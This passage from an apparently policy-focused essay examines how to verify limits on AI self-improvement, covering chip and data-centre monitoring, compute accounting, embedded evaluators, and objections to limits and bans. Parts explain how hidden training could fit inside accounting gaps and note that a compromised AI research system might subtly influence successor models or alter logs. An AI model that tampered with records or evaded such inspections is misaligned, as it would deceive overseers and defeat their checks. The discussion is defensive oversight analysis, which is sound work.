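Inspectors could test whether staff check changes properly before approving them by slipping 50 changes with known faults into the requests and counting how many the staff reject. If the staff approve 40 of them, their signatures mean very little. Because approval can be tested this way, it is the best candidate for a legal limit, although nobody has tried such a test on this scale. Measurements of speed would still be useful as a warning that the approvers need more time.

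### What outsiders can see

Chips are the easiest part of the process to check. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that governments could monitor a ban on superintelligence because so few companies make the equipment needed to build it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Regulators could require these companies to report who buys what, but they would also have to track the chips after the first sale, since a buyer can resell them or move them abroad.

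A foreign government could also look for buildings and electricity use. Miotti points out that large data centres use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. The government could estimate from this evidence how much computing a site could do, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model.

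An accounting check could narrow this down if the company cooperated. A site with 100,000 chips running day and night has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the company reports 45 million for customers, 15 million for training and 10 million for experiments, 2 million are unaccounted for, enough to keep almost 2,800 chips busy all month. The inspector would then ask what those chips were doing. Small gaps would be normal because some chips would have been broken or idle, and a company that cheated carefully would keep its secret work small enough to fit within such a gap.

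Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general purpose. Unlike a silo, the chips have more than one use, and a company can switch them overnight from serving customers to training models.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of the research itself. The 10 million chip-hours of experiments in the example look the same whether a person or an AI system chose them. Chip records are therefore much better for checking a limit on the size of training runs than a limit on who directs the research. Better algorithms also weaken these checks over time. If the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls by half every year, a project that takes 64,000 chips today will take 2,000 in five years, and 2,000 chips are much easier to hide. Miotti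 gives this as a reason to act soon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025, and Miotti wants an international agreement with a "trust but verify" system. Any such agreement would have to meet the requirements Anthropic set out for a pause, which are that several well-funded laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and that each can check that the others have stopped. Anthropic notes that the inspection systems for nuclear weapons treaties took decades to build, and thinks the world has much less time to build an inspection system for AI.

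### What inspectors inside a company could see

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside AI companies with access to internal material. They could see the missing information: who started a training run, which unreleased models exist, how many experiments people chose, and whether the person who approved a decision understood it. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit some embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

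More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), setting out what these promises should mean. They ask each company to admit several evaluator organisations with different expertise, which the companies don't own and which have no other major business with them. They say evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged staff and be free to publish their findings. Companies should not be able to sue them or cut off their funding for unwelcome conclusions.

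Access on those terms would go further than METR's work at Anthropic, where METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The same terms might still not have made METR's evidence public, because the signatories accept redactions that protect critical intellectual property or public safety, and Anthropic gave similar reasons for its deletions.

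Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to limit what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, though Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. Anthropic says that evaluators it has already worked with decide what they conclude and publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

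Another idea under discussion was to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets but make a common threshold harder to apply, since no evaluator could directly compare how two companies measure the same thing.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi calls the four organisations credible partners but writes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers know where to be suspicious.

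Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR report. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

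Internal messages would be very important for checking a limit on self-improvement. An approval form records who signed off on a proposal and when, but the signer's messages to a colleague might show that nobody had read it.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reason, but either way, employees who are unsure which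 conversations could get them dismissed will probably talk to evaluators less.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. This work is valuable, but evaluators could do it perfectly without finding out whether people still choose what the next model will be, so someone would have to ask them to check that too.

Whether a person approved a training run may be one of the easier questions to answer, because it doesn't require predicting how a model will behave. Such predictions are hard to test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. A rule about who decides is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows self-improvement once it is "safe".

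Inspectors would still need records they could trust. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research systems have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Such a system might also be able to alter the logs. The scheme in Huxiu would require tamper-proof experiment logs, which in practice means storing them where the company's AI systems have no write access.

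### Objections to any limit

If one company or country slows down, its rivals may overtake it. Anthropic acknowledges an enormous incentive to cheat secretly, because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Goldstein adds that a global pause is impossible without China, which Anthropic's report never mentions. The risk of being overtaken counts against any limit that slows research, even a narrow one, but it is a weak objection to inspections that only reveal how fast a company is progressing.

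A treaty can work even if inspectors miss some violations, as long as they detect the others in time. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 93 percent chance of finding one that takes a year. If AI systems do the research and the project takes only three months, the chance falls to 49 percent. Inspection becomes less reliable as AI research speeds up, which is a good reason to set it up early.

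Miotti suggests that countries in an agreement could respond to violations with sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower its own security forces. This argument is persuasive only if governments agree that they would lose control of the technology. A government that expected to keep control would have a strong reason to build it first. Miotti also points out that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This precedent supports limits on using a weapon better than limits on developing one, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

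A limit could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Inspections and licences that cost $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would bankrupt one with $30 million in the bank. Critics quoted by CNBC complain that the companies profiting from AI are writing the rules. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, since few companies have the huge data centre needed to train a frontier model.

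Models whose files anyone can download are a harder problem, because there is no single company to inspect. A government that took the limit seriously might want to restrict them, leaving a few companies in control of the best AI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, defended such models, arguing that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories would lose business if governments restricted open models, but they are right that closed models can fail without outsiders detecting it, which is also a reason to have inspectors.

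The danger may also not be real. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, predicted in November 2026 that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away. People inside AI companies generally take recursive self-improvement more seriously than academics do. Interviewees told The Attack Surface that this may be partly because people who believe in the technology choose to work at those companies. If so, the insiders' confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, although they have also seen models that academics haven't.

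Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But a limit can be reasonable even if he is right, because how much it slows progress depends partly on how fast the loop runs. If people need two weeks for each of the four decisions listed earlier, and can't work on them while the machines carry on, every new model takes eight weeks longer. A model that would have taken 26 weeks takes 34, which is annoying but bearable. If AI systems could produce a new model every two weeks, the kind of speed people are worried about, the same rule would stretch this to ten weeks and make progress five times slower.

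Governments might also write the rules badly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* opposes legal standards for now, mainly because policymakers probably couldn't design them effectively and because advanced AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. The disputes over measuring speed support this argument. But rules written after AI systems have taken over the research might come too late to keep people in charge of it. Asking companies to record who approves each training run also doesn't require much foresight.

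### Objections to a total ban

A ban on all use of AI to improve AI would also remove some of the tools that make AI safer. Ball notes that every frontier company relies on AI systems to watch other AI systems for misconduct, strengthen its security and help with alignment research. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and one person can review 100, the company would need 10,000 reviewers to replace the AI monitors, and it would more likely leave most tasks unreviewed.

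The main thing a ban can provide is time. Noahpinion lists better alignment and better security around biology laboratories among the precautions that a slowdown might allow. But if AI assistance makes alignment research four times as fast, a year's pause without that assistance produces only as much alignment research as three months with it. A total ban also couldn't neatly exempt safety work because, as Ball points out, research into how models work can make them more capable too.

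Ball also worries about patients waiting for new treatments. How much a ban would harm them depends on its wording. A ban on AI systems that plan and train their successors would let a laboratory keep using AI to design drugs and let people train a better drug-design model. A pause on all advanced AI development would stop people from training that better model.

A year's delay might lead to a million deaths, while the disaster it was meant to prevent would kill eight billion people. With those numbers, the delay would save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than one in 8,000. This calculation isn't enough to justify a total ban, because nobody can measure a change that small, and a ban could raise the risk by more than that if it moved research from companies with inspectors to secret projects without them.
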